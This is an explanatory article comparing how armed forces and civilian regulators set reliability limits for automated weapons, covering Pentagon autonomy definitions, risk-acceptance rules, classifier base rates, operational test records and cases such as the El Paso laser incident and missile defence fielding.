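# Do armed forces accept less reliable automation than civilian industries, and does that decide which AI is fielded first?

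## What does it mean for an automated weapon to be reliable enough?

An automated weapon uses software or machinery to do part of the work of finding, identifying or striking a target. Examples range from homing missiles, which steer themselves after a person aims them, to drones that search an area and attack what they recognise there. All of them sometimes fail by breaking down, missing or, occasionally, killing someone nobody meant to kill. Airliners and medical devices can also kill people, and most governments have outside regulators who decide how much failure to allow in them. Armed forces mostly make that decision about their weapons themselves, under their own rules and the law of war.

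People who write about military AI often claim that armed forces field automated systems with failure rates that a civilian safety regulator would reject, and that because of this tolerance, new AI capabilities are first used in war. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

Even if armed forces tolerate more failure, they can still adopt AI late, because tolerating faults doesn't speed up contracts or budgets. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight bottlenecks that slow the US military's use of AI, with autonomous drones as the case study. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo meant to reform the "historically lengthy" approval processes for weapons that shoot drones down. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*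 (2026), which sets US policy on AI for defence and intelligence, President Trump told agencies to close the gap between "what is available to the public and to our national security workforce", an order that makes sense only if the public had some of the better models first.

An armed force can be the first to field a capability simply because nobody else wants it. No delivery company needs software that steers a drone into a tank after jamming has cut the radio link. An army could hold such software to a very strict standard and still be its first user.

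Current US policy is to adopt AI quickly while keeping it reliable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the White House memorandum as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Yet in the same memorandum, the White House requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". How much these demands conflict depends on what "reliable" means and how much reliability is enough.

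### Reliability, safety and effectiveness

The White House defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Engineers measure it as the probability that a system does what it is meant to do, for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. A reliability figure is close to useless without those conditions, because a seeker that finds its target 95 times in 100 on a clear test range may find it only 60 times in 100 against an enemy with decoys.

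Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and effectiveness is whether the weapon's users get the result they need, such as a sunk ship or a base still standing. A weapon can easily be reliable, safe or effective without being all three. A missile that fails to launch is unreliable but harms no bystander. A missile that launches, locks on, flies straight and destroys the wrong aircraft has worked mechanically, and an engineer who logged only the hardware would record a success. A jammer might run for a year without a fault and hurt nobody, but achieve nothing because the enemy's drones no longer use radio.

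The Pentagon defines failure more broadly than a hardware engineer would. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, includes any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Possible causes include operator error, confusing controls, coding mistakes, jamming, spoofing and decoys. So the shot at the wrong aircraft counts as a failure even if every part worked. The list also differs from civilian engineering, where the hazards are things like bad weather, because it includes the actions of an enemy who studies the system in order to defeat it.

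In its autonomy directive, the Department of Defense asks weapon designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It defines this as reducing unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack, "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, however safe it is for bystanders. But the directive contains no failure rate. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" without stating them, and it ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Named officials therefore judge weapon by weapon what is reliable enough, and the directive provides no number that could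 settle whether the military standard is laxer than the civilian one.

### Who bears the failure

"Tolerance for failure" also hides the matter of who gets hurt. Three kinds of failure need separate treatment.

In a mission failure, the weapon does not do its job, as when a drone loses its way or a missile is a dud. The force that launched it bears the loss. If the drone was attritable, meaning cheap enough that its users expect and accept its loss, the force may have bought spares for this reason.

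Harm to one's own side includes friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, and accidents such as a warhead exploding in its launcher. This kind of failure draws political attention. A week after the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the "risks to U.S. servicemembers, allies, and partners" from a hasty revision. He asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce those risks if it sped up fielding or compressed testing (Gallego, 2026).

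Harm to civilians falls on people who had no part in the decision to field the weapon and who often live in another country. The US Department of Defense counts collateral damage as an unintended engagement only where it goes "beyond those [levels] consistent with the law of war", the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. If a commander foresees that a strike will kill two civilians, lawfully accepts that, and the strike kills two civilians, nothing has failed under this definition. Civil aviation has no comparable class of bystander deaths that the operator planned for, so a comparison of failure rates alone will miss this difference.

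A single failure can be of more than one kind. An air-defence battery that lets a missile through has failed in its mission and also exposed soldiers or townspeople to harm. A drone that misses a tank may hit a farmyard. A report that a weapon "fails 30 percent of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without a breakdown of the failures by kind. An army might tolerate misses but still ground a weapon after one friendly-fire death, in which case the claim that armed forces tolerate more failure would be true only of misses.

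### Why a 99 percent accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

Many automated weapons depend on a classifier, software that sorts what the sensors detect into targets and everything else. The classifier can produce a false positive, labeling something a target when it is not one, or a false negative, missing a target that is there.

Suppose an air-defence radar follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile and 990 harmless, and its classifier is right 99 percent of the time on both kinds. On average, it correctly flags 9.9 hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, which is also 9.9. It almost never misses a hostile track, but half of the roughly 20 alarms the operator sees are false.

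Nothing in the classifier is broken. The harmless tracks so outnumber the hostile ones that a small error rate on the large group yields as many alarms as a high success rate on the small group. Statisticians call the share of real targets in the whole the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of hostile tracks that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of harmless tracks that it flags by mistake, then the share of alarms that are correct is

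*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *s* at 99 percent and *f* at 1 percent, the result swings widely with the base rate:

| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |

The same software might therefore be trustworthy during a mass drone attack but dangerous on a quiet night near an airline route. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to reliability. A classifier that labeled every track harmless would classify 990 of the original 1,000 correctly, or 99 percent, but would miss every attacker.

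Engineers can trade false positives for false negatives by changing how much evidence the software needs before it raises an alarm. Requiring more evidence reduces false positives but increases false negatives. This shifts danger from airliners and returning friendly pilots, which the weapon might attack by mistake, to the ship, which it might fail to defend. A crew under attack and an airline passenger would reasonably choose different thresholds.

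A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose another sensor, also 99 percent right on both kinds, examines the 20 or so alarms. It passes about 9.8 real alarms and only 0.1 false ones. But if the second check relies on the same faulty radar return, or if the person doing it just believes the first answer, it adds nothing. The best-known success of a human check came in 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a computerised warning of an American missile launch and chose not to pass it up the chain. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, notes that Petrov believed, correctly, that the warning was false. The base rate supported his judgement, because real nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will produce mostly false alarms.

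### Per hour, per use, per lifetime

Engineers state failure rates in different units, and the choice of unit can change which of two systems looks more reliable. Airliners fly for decades, so a rate per flight hour suits them. A missile is stored for years and then used once, so its makers count failures per launch. The buyer of a vehicle or ship may care about the chance of a serious failure over its whole service life.

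Whether a missile is less reliable than an airliner depends on whether failures are measured per hour, per use or over a service life. Suppose, using invented figures, that an airliner suffers a certain dangerous failure once in 100,000 flight hours and a missile fails once in 100 launches, with each flight lasting one minute. Per flight hour, the missile's failure rate is 0.6, which is 60,000 times the airliner's. Per use, the missile is only 500 times worse, because a two-hour airline flight has a 1 in 50,000 risk of the failure. Over a service life, the airliner is more likely to fail. It has about a 55 percent chance of at least one such failure in 80,000 flight hours, while the missile flies only once and has a 1 percent chance.

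If a system fails with probability *p* per use, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Both formulas assume that the risk stays the same from one use or hour to the next, which is doubtful for a weapon when the enemy is learning to counter it. Comparing the results also means little unless the failures are of the same kind, since a missile that fails to launch and an airliner that loses its controls would each count as one failure.

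Classifiers need the same treatment. If 990 harmless tracks cross the screen each day, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of them will raise about ten false alarms a day. Whether that matters depends on how the weapon responds to an alarm.

### Three levels of autonomy

The Pentagon classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. The definitions here come from the 2023 text of the directive. In June 2026, the White House told the Pentagon to update it within 90 days.

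The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters without further orders.

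An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects and engages targets by itself, but its operators can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The usual example is a missile defence system that fires on incoming missiles by itself while a crew watches, ready to halt it. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists missile defence among the autonomous weapons that dozens of militaries already use and broadly accept. The value of the supervision depends on how long the crew has to step in, which may be only a few seconds against a fast missile.

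A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of a fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself to a target that a person has identified. The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may also find possible targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the target.

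In everyday debate, autonomous weapons are described as having a human "out of the loop", operator-supervised ones "on the loop", and semi-autonomous ones "in the loop". These terms cause confusion even inside the Pentagon. One official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not use that phrase, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that choose targets with no operator involved. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, need not mean manual control of the weapon.

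The same weapon can operate at different levels of autonomy. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as able to complete a mission alone, with an operator "on the loop" who can interrupt it. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that in practice an operator still had to approve each attack, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in use. A commander's policy can therefore determine whether a false positive leads directly to an attack or goes to an operator for approval first.

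The Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank. This distinction can be hard to apply in the field. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical case in which a drone swarm is sent against a formation that a scout spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether drones that hunt them down one by one are still attacking the target the operator chose.

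Reliability is harder to define for targeting software. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should treat software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them as a weapon system in its own right, because people still apply that term to the drone or missile that hits the target. Suppose such software wrongly marks a house as a command post, an officer approves the strike, and a semi-autonomous missile works perfectly and hits the house. Whether the Pentagon would count the strike as an unintended engagement depends on whether the officer's intended target was the house itself or the enemy believed to be inside.

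## Do military safety rules allow more failures than civilian ones?

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains no failure rate, but weapon engineers also follow a general safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which defines probability levels. Its lowest level can be as strict as the limit for airliners, or stricter. The bigger difference is that a civilian regulator can refuse to certify an unsafe airliner, while the military standard and its companion rules name the official who may accept a risk, however high.

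### What civilian regulators demand

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of airliner, and airlines may not carry passengers in a type that it has refused. One of its rules requires any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to meeting that rule, turns this phrase and its milder relatives into probabilities per flight hour:

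| Failure | Worst typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

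The figure of one in a billion is the target accident rate divided by the number of failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target is fewer than one accident per 10 million hours, and a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 such conditions.

The FAA treats its failure probabilities as guidelines, and meeting them supplies "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, so designers need backups. Manufacturers also have to show compliance largely by analysis, long before the aircraft has flown a billion hours, and the analysis can be wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a bad reading from one sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018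 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times, and the 2024 guide follows that instruction.

Failure rates suit hardware, because engineers can count how often a pump or a sensor breaks. Software doesn't wear out, and a coding error causes the same fault whenever the triggering conditions arise. For software the FAA accepts DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA, which specifies how much checking developers must do but gives no permitted failure rate. Its five levels, A to E, are based on the worst failure the software could cause. Level A, for software that could bring down the aircraft, has 71 objectives, including testing to show that each condition in a decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own. Level D has 26 objectives and level E has none. Much of the work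 is tracing code back to written requirements, which is hard for a neural network because its behaviour comes from training data.

Cars are regulated less strictly. Under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for electronic systems, engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could keep control. For the highest grade, the usual target is fewer than 10 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours. But no US law requires carmakers to follow the standard. They certify their own cars against federal safety rules and sell them without prior approval, though the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall afterwards. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale.

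Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, which has them set their own criteria for acceptable risk and lets them weigh any remaining risk against the medical benefit. The standard sets no fixed failure rate. The US Food and Drug Administration then decides whether a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, may go on sale. So the idea that civilian regulators reject unreliable products is much more accurate for airliners and pacemakers than for American cars.

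### The Pentagon's risk matrix

The current edition of the military standard is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), as amended in September 2023. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the amended version as the most current, and the U.S. Air Force (2026) still cited edition E in a May 2026 safety supplement. A new edition may come, since Pentagon specialists had found 62 gaps in the standard, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024).

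Engineers who follow the standard list the ways a system could cause unintended death, injury, damage or loss. They rate each hazard for severity and probability, then use a matrix to convert the two ratings into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. They should design the hazard out if they can, and rely on warning signs and training only as a last resort. An official must accept any remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it.

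A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently and totally disable one person, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. In an engineering instruction, the Department of Defense (2020) specifies who may accept each level of risk. The table below combines the rules for a catastrophic hazard. Its last column converts each probability into an hourly rate for a system with a service life of 5,000 hours.

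| Probability over the system's life | Risk level | Who may accept it | Mishaps per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | Component acquisition executive | 20,000 or more |
| Probable: from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | Component acquisition executive | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| Occasional: from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Component acquisition executive | 200 to 2,000 |
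| Remote: from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Program executive officer | 0.2 to 200 |
| Improbable: under 1 in 1 million | Medium | Program manager | Under 0.2 |

A component acquisition executive is the top buying official of a military service. A program executive officer oversees a group of related programmes, and a program manager runs one. A representative of the system's users must also agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. Most of the numbers come from an optional appendix. A programme may use its own version of the matrix if its service approves.

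The matrix allows much more frequent failures when the equipment is cheap. If a $20,000 drone crashes in an empty field, the loss is below $100,000 and counts as negligible, so even a drone that crashes constantly is only a Medium risk, which the program manager can accept. Losing an unoccupied $30 million aircraft counts as catastrophic, the same category as killing someone. A missile that misses and lands harmlessly barely counts as a safety problem, because the Pentagon covers misses under separate performance and reliability requirements.

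### Converting one standard into the other

Suppose a failure that could destroy a military aircraft and kill its crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening over a service life of 5,000 hours. That is 2 in 10 million per hour, or 200 times the 1 in a billion that the FAA's guideline allows on an airliner. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the hazard is classed as Occasional, which makes it a High risk that the component acquisition executive may accept. If engineers lower the estimate to just under 1 in 1,000, the hazard becomes Remote and a program executive officer may accept it. In a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, the chance of at least one crash from this cause over their service lives is about 63 percent.

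The lowest military level, by contrast, is one in a million. Over 5,000 hours, that is 0.2 per billion hours, five times stricter than the civilian limit. For a system with a life of 1,000 hours, the two match. A failure that just meets the FAA's limit has a 5 in a million chance of happening over 5,000 hours, or 8 in 100,000 over the 80,000 hours that an airliner might fly. Both figures fall in the Remote band, so a catastrophic failure that is just rare enough for an airliner would count as a Serious risk under the military matrix, and a program executive officer would have to sign for it.

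This comparison depends on the unit used to state probability. The appendix lets programmes use probability per service life, per flight hour, per missile firing or per year. If a programme uses flight hours, "Improbable" means less than 1 in a million per hour, a limit 1,000 times the FAA's.

"Catastrophic" also covers more failures in the military standard, where one death is enough, than in the FAA's definition, which needs at least two. The FAA classes a failure that could kill only one passenger as "hazardous" and limits it to about 1 in 10 million per hour. If the failure in the example could kill one passenger and nobody else, its rate of 2 in 10 million would be twice the civilian limit instead of 200 times. It might even pass, because the FAA treats a factor of three as close enough at that level. The 200-fold gap applies to a crash that kills a crew, but it doesn't measure how much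 laxer military rules are in general.

Like the FAA, the Pentagon does not rely on failure probabilities for software. The Department of Defense considers it "difficult at best" to determine how likely a software function is to fail, so it sets the amount of checking by how severe the consequences could be and how much control the software has. If software could kill someone and nothing else could catch its mistakes in time, developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. They may skip analysing the code if a person or another system must complete each command and there are independent safeguards. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), an engineering paper, suggests borrowing from the car industry's standard because the military one gives little detail on which precautions each level of risk requires.

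Military and civilian approaches to software differ when a developer hasn't done the required work. An aircraft manufacturer that skipped level A objectives would have to satisfy the FAA by some other means. A military program manager may record the risk as High and prepare a case for accepting it. Program managers can also do this for autonomous weapons, because MIL-STD-882E is among the standards that apply under Directive 3000.09, according to DeLuca and Vega's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (2024).

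### Who can refuse

The Pentagon's safety standard defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the responsible official "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition is circular, and the standard's risk matrix does not prohibit any level of risk. A hazard with an even chance of killing a soldier during the system's life is rated High, which only means that a more senior official must accept the risk. Engineers must reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", and the program manager is responsible for those constraints as well as for safety.

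The signature need not be a formality, because any of these officials can refuse to give it, and the users' representative has something close to a veto over the worst risks. The Pentagon also treats formal acceptance as important when it evaluates other standards. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes how a working group identified 31 outside standards that might replace MIL-STD-882E and found only one, a commercial standard, worth a full evaluation. The group rejected it because, among other faults, it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard.

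Still, everyone with a say in the decision belongs to the department that wants the weapon, including the representative of the troops who will use it. No one represents civilians who might be nearby.

Some of the officials who sign off on risks have also been told to move faster. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from November 2025, creates "portfolio acquisition executives" who can move money and adjust a system's features to deliver on time. According to Air Force Times' *Pentagon wants ‘calculated’ risk culture in weapons buying revamp*, these posts replace program executive officers, and the Pentagon wants the new executives to take calculated risks. Program executive officers decide whether to accept Serious risks, so the new executives will presumably inherit that job.

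Military aircraft follow the same pattern. Each US service, rather than the FAA, approves its own fighters and bombers. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* explains how its officials assess and accept risks. An earlier Air Force bulletin allowed a military type certificate only after the required risk assessment. Armed forces can also choose to meet the civilian standard. The Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which Boeing based on an airliner, has FAA certification.

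Britain has moved partway towards the civilian model. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The government later set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the people who buy and fly military aircraft, though still inside the Ministry of Defence. So military safety rules can include an independent regulator, and the American arrangement is a choice. Civilian regulation is also less strict and less independent than it looks, because the FAA can grant exemptions from its own rules and delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees.

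### The 1 percent rule for cluster munitions

Hales reports that the 2023 amendment to MIL-STD-882E added a definition of civilian harm, covering deaths, injuries and damage from military operations during hostilities, and an instruction for programmes to identify requirements for reducing it. The Pentagon had in mind features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or reduce the size of its explosion. None of the changes Hales lists sets a maximum rate of civilian harm.

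The Pentagon once set a numerical limit on weapon failures largely to protect civilians. Cluster munitions are shells, rockets and bombs that scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives, known as submunitions. A submunition that fails to explode has failed in its mission, and it can also kill whoever disturbs it years later. In June 2008 Defence Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy under which, after 2018, US forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their armed submunitions unexploded. Until then, a combatant commander, who typically leads US forces across a whole region, could approve the use of less reliable ones, but the policy had no provision for waivers after that date.

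The absolute limit never took effect. In November 2017 Deputy Defence Secretary Patrick Shanahan allowed the forces to keep their existing stocks until better munitions replaced them, and set no deadline. Combatant commanders may still approve the use of older munitions in extreme situations. These munitions were going to be banned, but a senior officer may now accept the risk of using them, which is how MIL-STD-882 treats every other hazard.

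The Pentagon has not publicly returned to the 2008 rule. Congress separately barred exports of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1 percent, but in July 2023 President Biden used a waiver to send artillery shells to Ukraine. Pentagon officials put the dud rate of those shells at no more than 2.35 percent. If each shell carries 72 submunitions, a thousand shells would leave 720 duds at 1 percent and about 1,700 at 2.35 percent.

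### The laser at El Paso

Inside the United States, a military system can come into conflict with a civilian regulator, as happened in Texas in February 2026. The FAA abruptly closed the airspace around El Paso's airport and said the closure would last 10 days. According to Flightradar24's *FAA closes El Paso airspace* (2026), the order prohibited flights below about 18,000 feet within 10 nautical miles. The FAA lifted it after 7 hours and 24 minutes, and airlines and other operators cancelled 19 percent of El Paso's traffic that day.

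Officials gave conflicting explanations. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, blamed a drone from a Mexican drug cartel. He wrote that the FAA and the military had acted "swiftly" and that the threat was over. But a source on Capitol Hill told NPR that the Defense Department had deployed anti-drone technology before the FAA finished its safety assessment, according to OPB's *The airspace around El Paso is open again* (2026). Veronica Escobar, who represents the area in Congress, also doubted Duffy's version.

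Other officials, speaking anonymously, described an anti-drone laser. One told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection fire it at a suspected cartel drone, and that the target now appeared to have been a mylar party balloon. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) attributed the shot to the Department of Homeland Security, the border agency's parent, and one of its unnamed sources also said the object was a balloon.

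The FAA had apparently wanted only a short delay. WSB-TV, relaying the Associated Press, reported that the agency had told the Pentagon it needed 24 hours for a safety risk assessment. The two sides were due to discuss the laser on 20 February, according to ASIS International, and the 10-day closure would have ended the next day. According to *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures*, an online encyclopedia entry that relays the New York Times, a senior FAA lawyer repeatedly warned that the agency would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated laser tests stopped. After the balloon came down on 9 February, the Pentagon told the FAA that the tests would continue.

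If the target was a balloon, the laser's users fired on a false positive near a busy airport and were lucky that nobody was harmed. Hitting a party balloon by mistake does little harm in itself, but the FAA was concerned about aircraft and had not yet worked out how the laser might affect them. With the tests set to continue, it grounded airliners, over which it has clear authority, and left the laser to the Pentagon.

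## How often are systems fielded despite poor test results, and how often held back?

American safety rules let officials accept high risks. The best evidence of how often they do so comes from operational tests, in which ordinary troops try a new system in realistic conditions, usually before the Pentagon commits to mass production. In 1983 Congress created an office to oversee these tests, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Its reports show that the Pentagon routinely buys systems that have missed their reliability targets. The Pentagon has also delayed dozens of systems because they performed badly, and it kept some automated ones out of use for years because they might have hurt their own users.

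### Bought below target

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study that the Pentagon requested, looks at 52 major systems on which the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reported to Congress between 2006 and 2011. Half missed their reliability requirements, but the Pentagon cancelled none, and all 52 went into full-rate production.

Test results were poor in other years too. The National Research Council cites figures showing that only a third of the Army's largest programmes met their reliability requirements in operational tests between 1997 and 2006. The Pentagon estimated that the share of such tests that met the requirement fell from 41 percent in the late 1980s to 20 percent in the late 1990s. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, blamed the reforms of the mid-1990s, which scrapped many military standards and cut engineering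 staff.

DOT&E also gives each system two broader verdicts. A system is effective if typical troops can use it to accomplish its mission. It is suitable if they can keep it running, maintain it and use it safely, so suitability includes reliability. The table combines DOT&E's figures for the years up to 2007 with those in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| Period | Effective | Suitable |
|---|---|---|
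| 1983 to 2007 | not given | 72% (103 of 144) |
| Fiscal years 2016 to 2024 | 53% (89 of 167) | 48% (77 of 159) |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 36% (4 of 11) | 23% (3 of 13) |

The fall in 2025 is weak evidence that systems are getting worse. If the true share of suitable systems were still 48 percent, a batch of 13 would do at least this badly by chance about 6 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for effectiveness is about 20 percent. Four of the seven systems that were not rated effective were rated partly effective.

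The longer decline from 72 to 48 percent is based on many more systems, but part of it may come from harder tests. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* describes a targeting system meant to help Navy helicopters hit small, fast boats. The system seemed to meet its requirements when analysts averaged all the results, but a more careful analysis found that it was failing badly in one set of conditions.

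None of these verdicts can stop a purchase. In fiscal 2004, 7 of 14 systems proved unsuitable, and DOT&E afterwards complained that more systems were "going to the field despite being unsuitable as tested". A current example is the AARGM-ER, a Navy missile for attacking enemy radars. According to FlightGlobal, one of the missile's three tests in fiscal 2025 succeeded, and the Navy plans to declare it operational before the date DOT&E expects for its main operational test.

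The Pentagon is also putting more programmes on a fast track meant to take no more than five years. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that 18 of 40 programmes entered the fast track with immature technology. DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track efforts in February 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In July 2026 DOT&E also made the public record harder to find by removing the links to 25 years of its annual reports, as the watchdog group POGO documented.

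### What a missed target means

Some reliability targets are stricter than the mission requires. The Air Force wanted a new long-range radar, 3DELRR, to run for 30 days (720 hours) without a critical failure, so it asked for an average of 720 hours between such failures. But a radar with that average has only a 37 percent chance of lasting 30 days, since e^(−720/720) is 0.37. A 90 percent chance would require an average of more than 6,800 hours. DOT&E pointed out that the radar could be available for nearly as much of the time with far fewer hours between failures if crews repaired it quickly. The Air Force lowered the target to 495 hours. A radar that averaged 600 hours would have missed the original target but met the new one.

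Other shortfalls do harm. An unreliable system needs more spare parts and mechanics. The National Research Council cites an estimate that one model of Seahawk helicopter would have cost $592 million less to run over 20 years if it had gone 2.4 hours longer between failures. The council also warns that unreliable systems can endanger the troops who depend on them.

Some of these problems shrink after a system enters service. In a DOT&E survey of 90 programmes, 44 percent met their reliability thresholds in the initial operational test, before fielding, and 57 percent did so in follow-on tests after it. The improvement fits a habit of fielding systems first and repairing them later, but more than four in ten still fell short after fielding.

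The Pentagon's 50 percent failure rate and the FAA's one in a billion measure different things. The Pentagon's figure is the share of products that missed the buyer's own reliability target, and many of those misses involved breakdowns that hurt nobody. The FAA's figure concerns failures that could destroy an airliner. Airlines have also bought jets with engines that the FAA had certified as safe but that needed far more repairs than the makers had promised. It is more useful to compare who bears the risk of an unreliable product. A commercial manufacturer loses sales and pays warranty claims if its product keeps breaking, the National Research Council notes, whereas the Pentagon commits itself to large purchases before it knows how reliable a system is, so most of the risk falls on the government and the troops.

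### How often bad results cause delay

Poor test results can delay a programme. In 2014 DOT&E examined 115 programmes that had run at least six months late and found that in 87 of them, or 76 percent, testing had revealed performance problems that had to be fixed before the programme could continue. Delays ran from six months to 15 years, and the Pentagon later cancelled some of the programmes. Difficulties in running the tests contributed to only 26 of the delays and were never the only cause.

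One of the delayed systems was a network that combines radar data from ships and aircraft into a single picture. When the Navy tested it on the E-2D, a radar plane, it often showed one aircraft as two, an error the earlier version made much less often. The false second aircraft could mislead anyone deciding whether to shoot. The Navy postponed full production until engineers could find and fix the cause.

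DOT&E chose the 115 programmes because they were late, so the 76 percent figure does not show how often a bad test leads to a delay. Measuring that would require counting all systems with bad results and how many of them the Pentagon held back. The study of 52 systems comes closer, but it records only whether each one eventually went into production, not how long it waited or what engineers fixed in the meantime. A system can be delayed for repairs and then bought while still below its target, so it can appear in both records.

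### The interceptors in Alaska

The Pentagon fielded its missile defence system before testing was complete. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered it to begin deploying defences against long-range missiles by 2004. The main part of the system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, fires an interceptor from Alaska or California. In space the interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that finds the incoming warhead and steers into it, far too fast for a person to guide.

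GAO's *Missile Defense* (February 2004) warned that by the September deadline for fielding interceptors, the Missile Defense Agency would not have completed many of the flight-test improvements recommended by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. One of them was to vary the launch sites and intercept areas to make the tests less predictable. GAO later reported that the agency met the deadline anyway, with interceptors in their silos by the end of September. By December 2005 the agency had fielded 10 of the 20 interceptors it had planned, but GAO said flight-test delays had left it unable to verify how well the system worked.

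GAO blamed time pressure. The Missile Defense Agency had developed the technology, finished the design and built the interceptors all at once, before testing the whole system. For two projects it was not about to field, an airborne laser and a faster interceptor, the agency first required proof that the technology worked. The Pentagon later cancelled both.

The first five intercept tests, as listed by the Arms Control Association, produced a hit, two misses and then two hits. Two more hits and a miss in 2002 brought the total to five hits in eight attempts before deployment. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch. The Pentagon later counted 9 successes in 17 tests, with three misses in the latest four, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which considered even that count generous. Successful tests in 2017, 2019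 and 2023 brought that count to 12 in 20.

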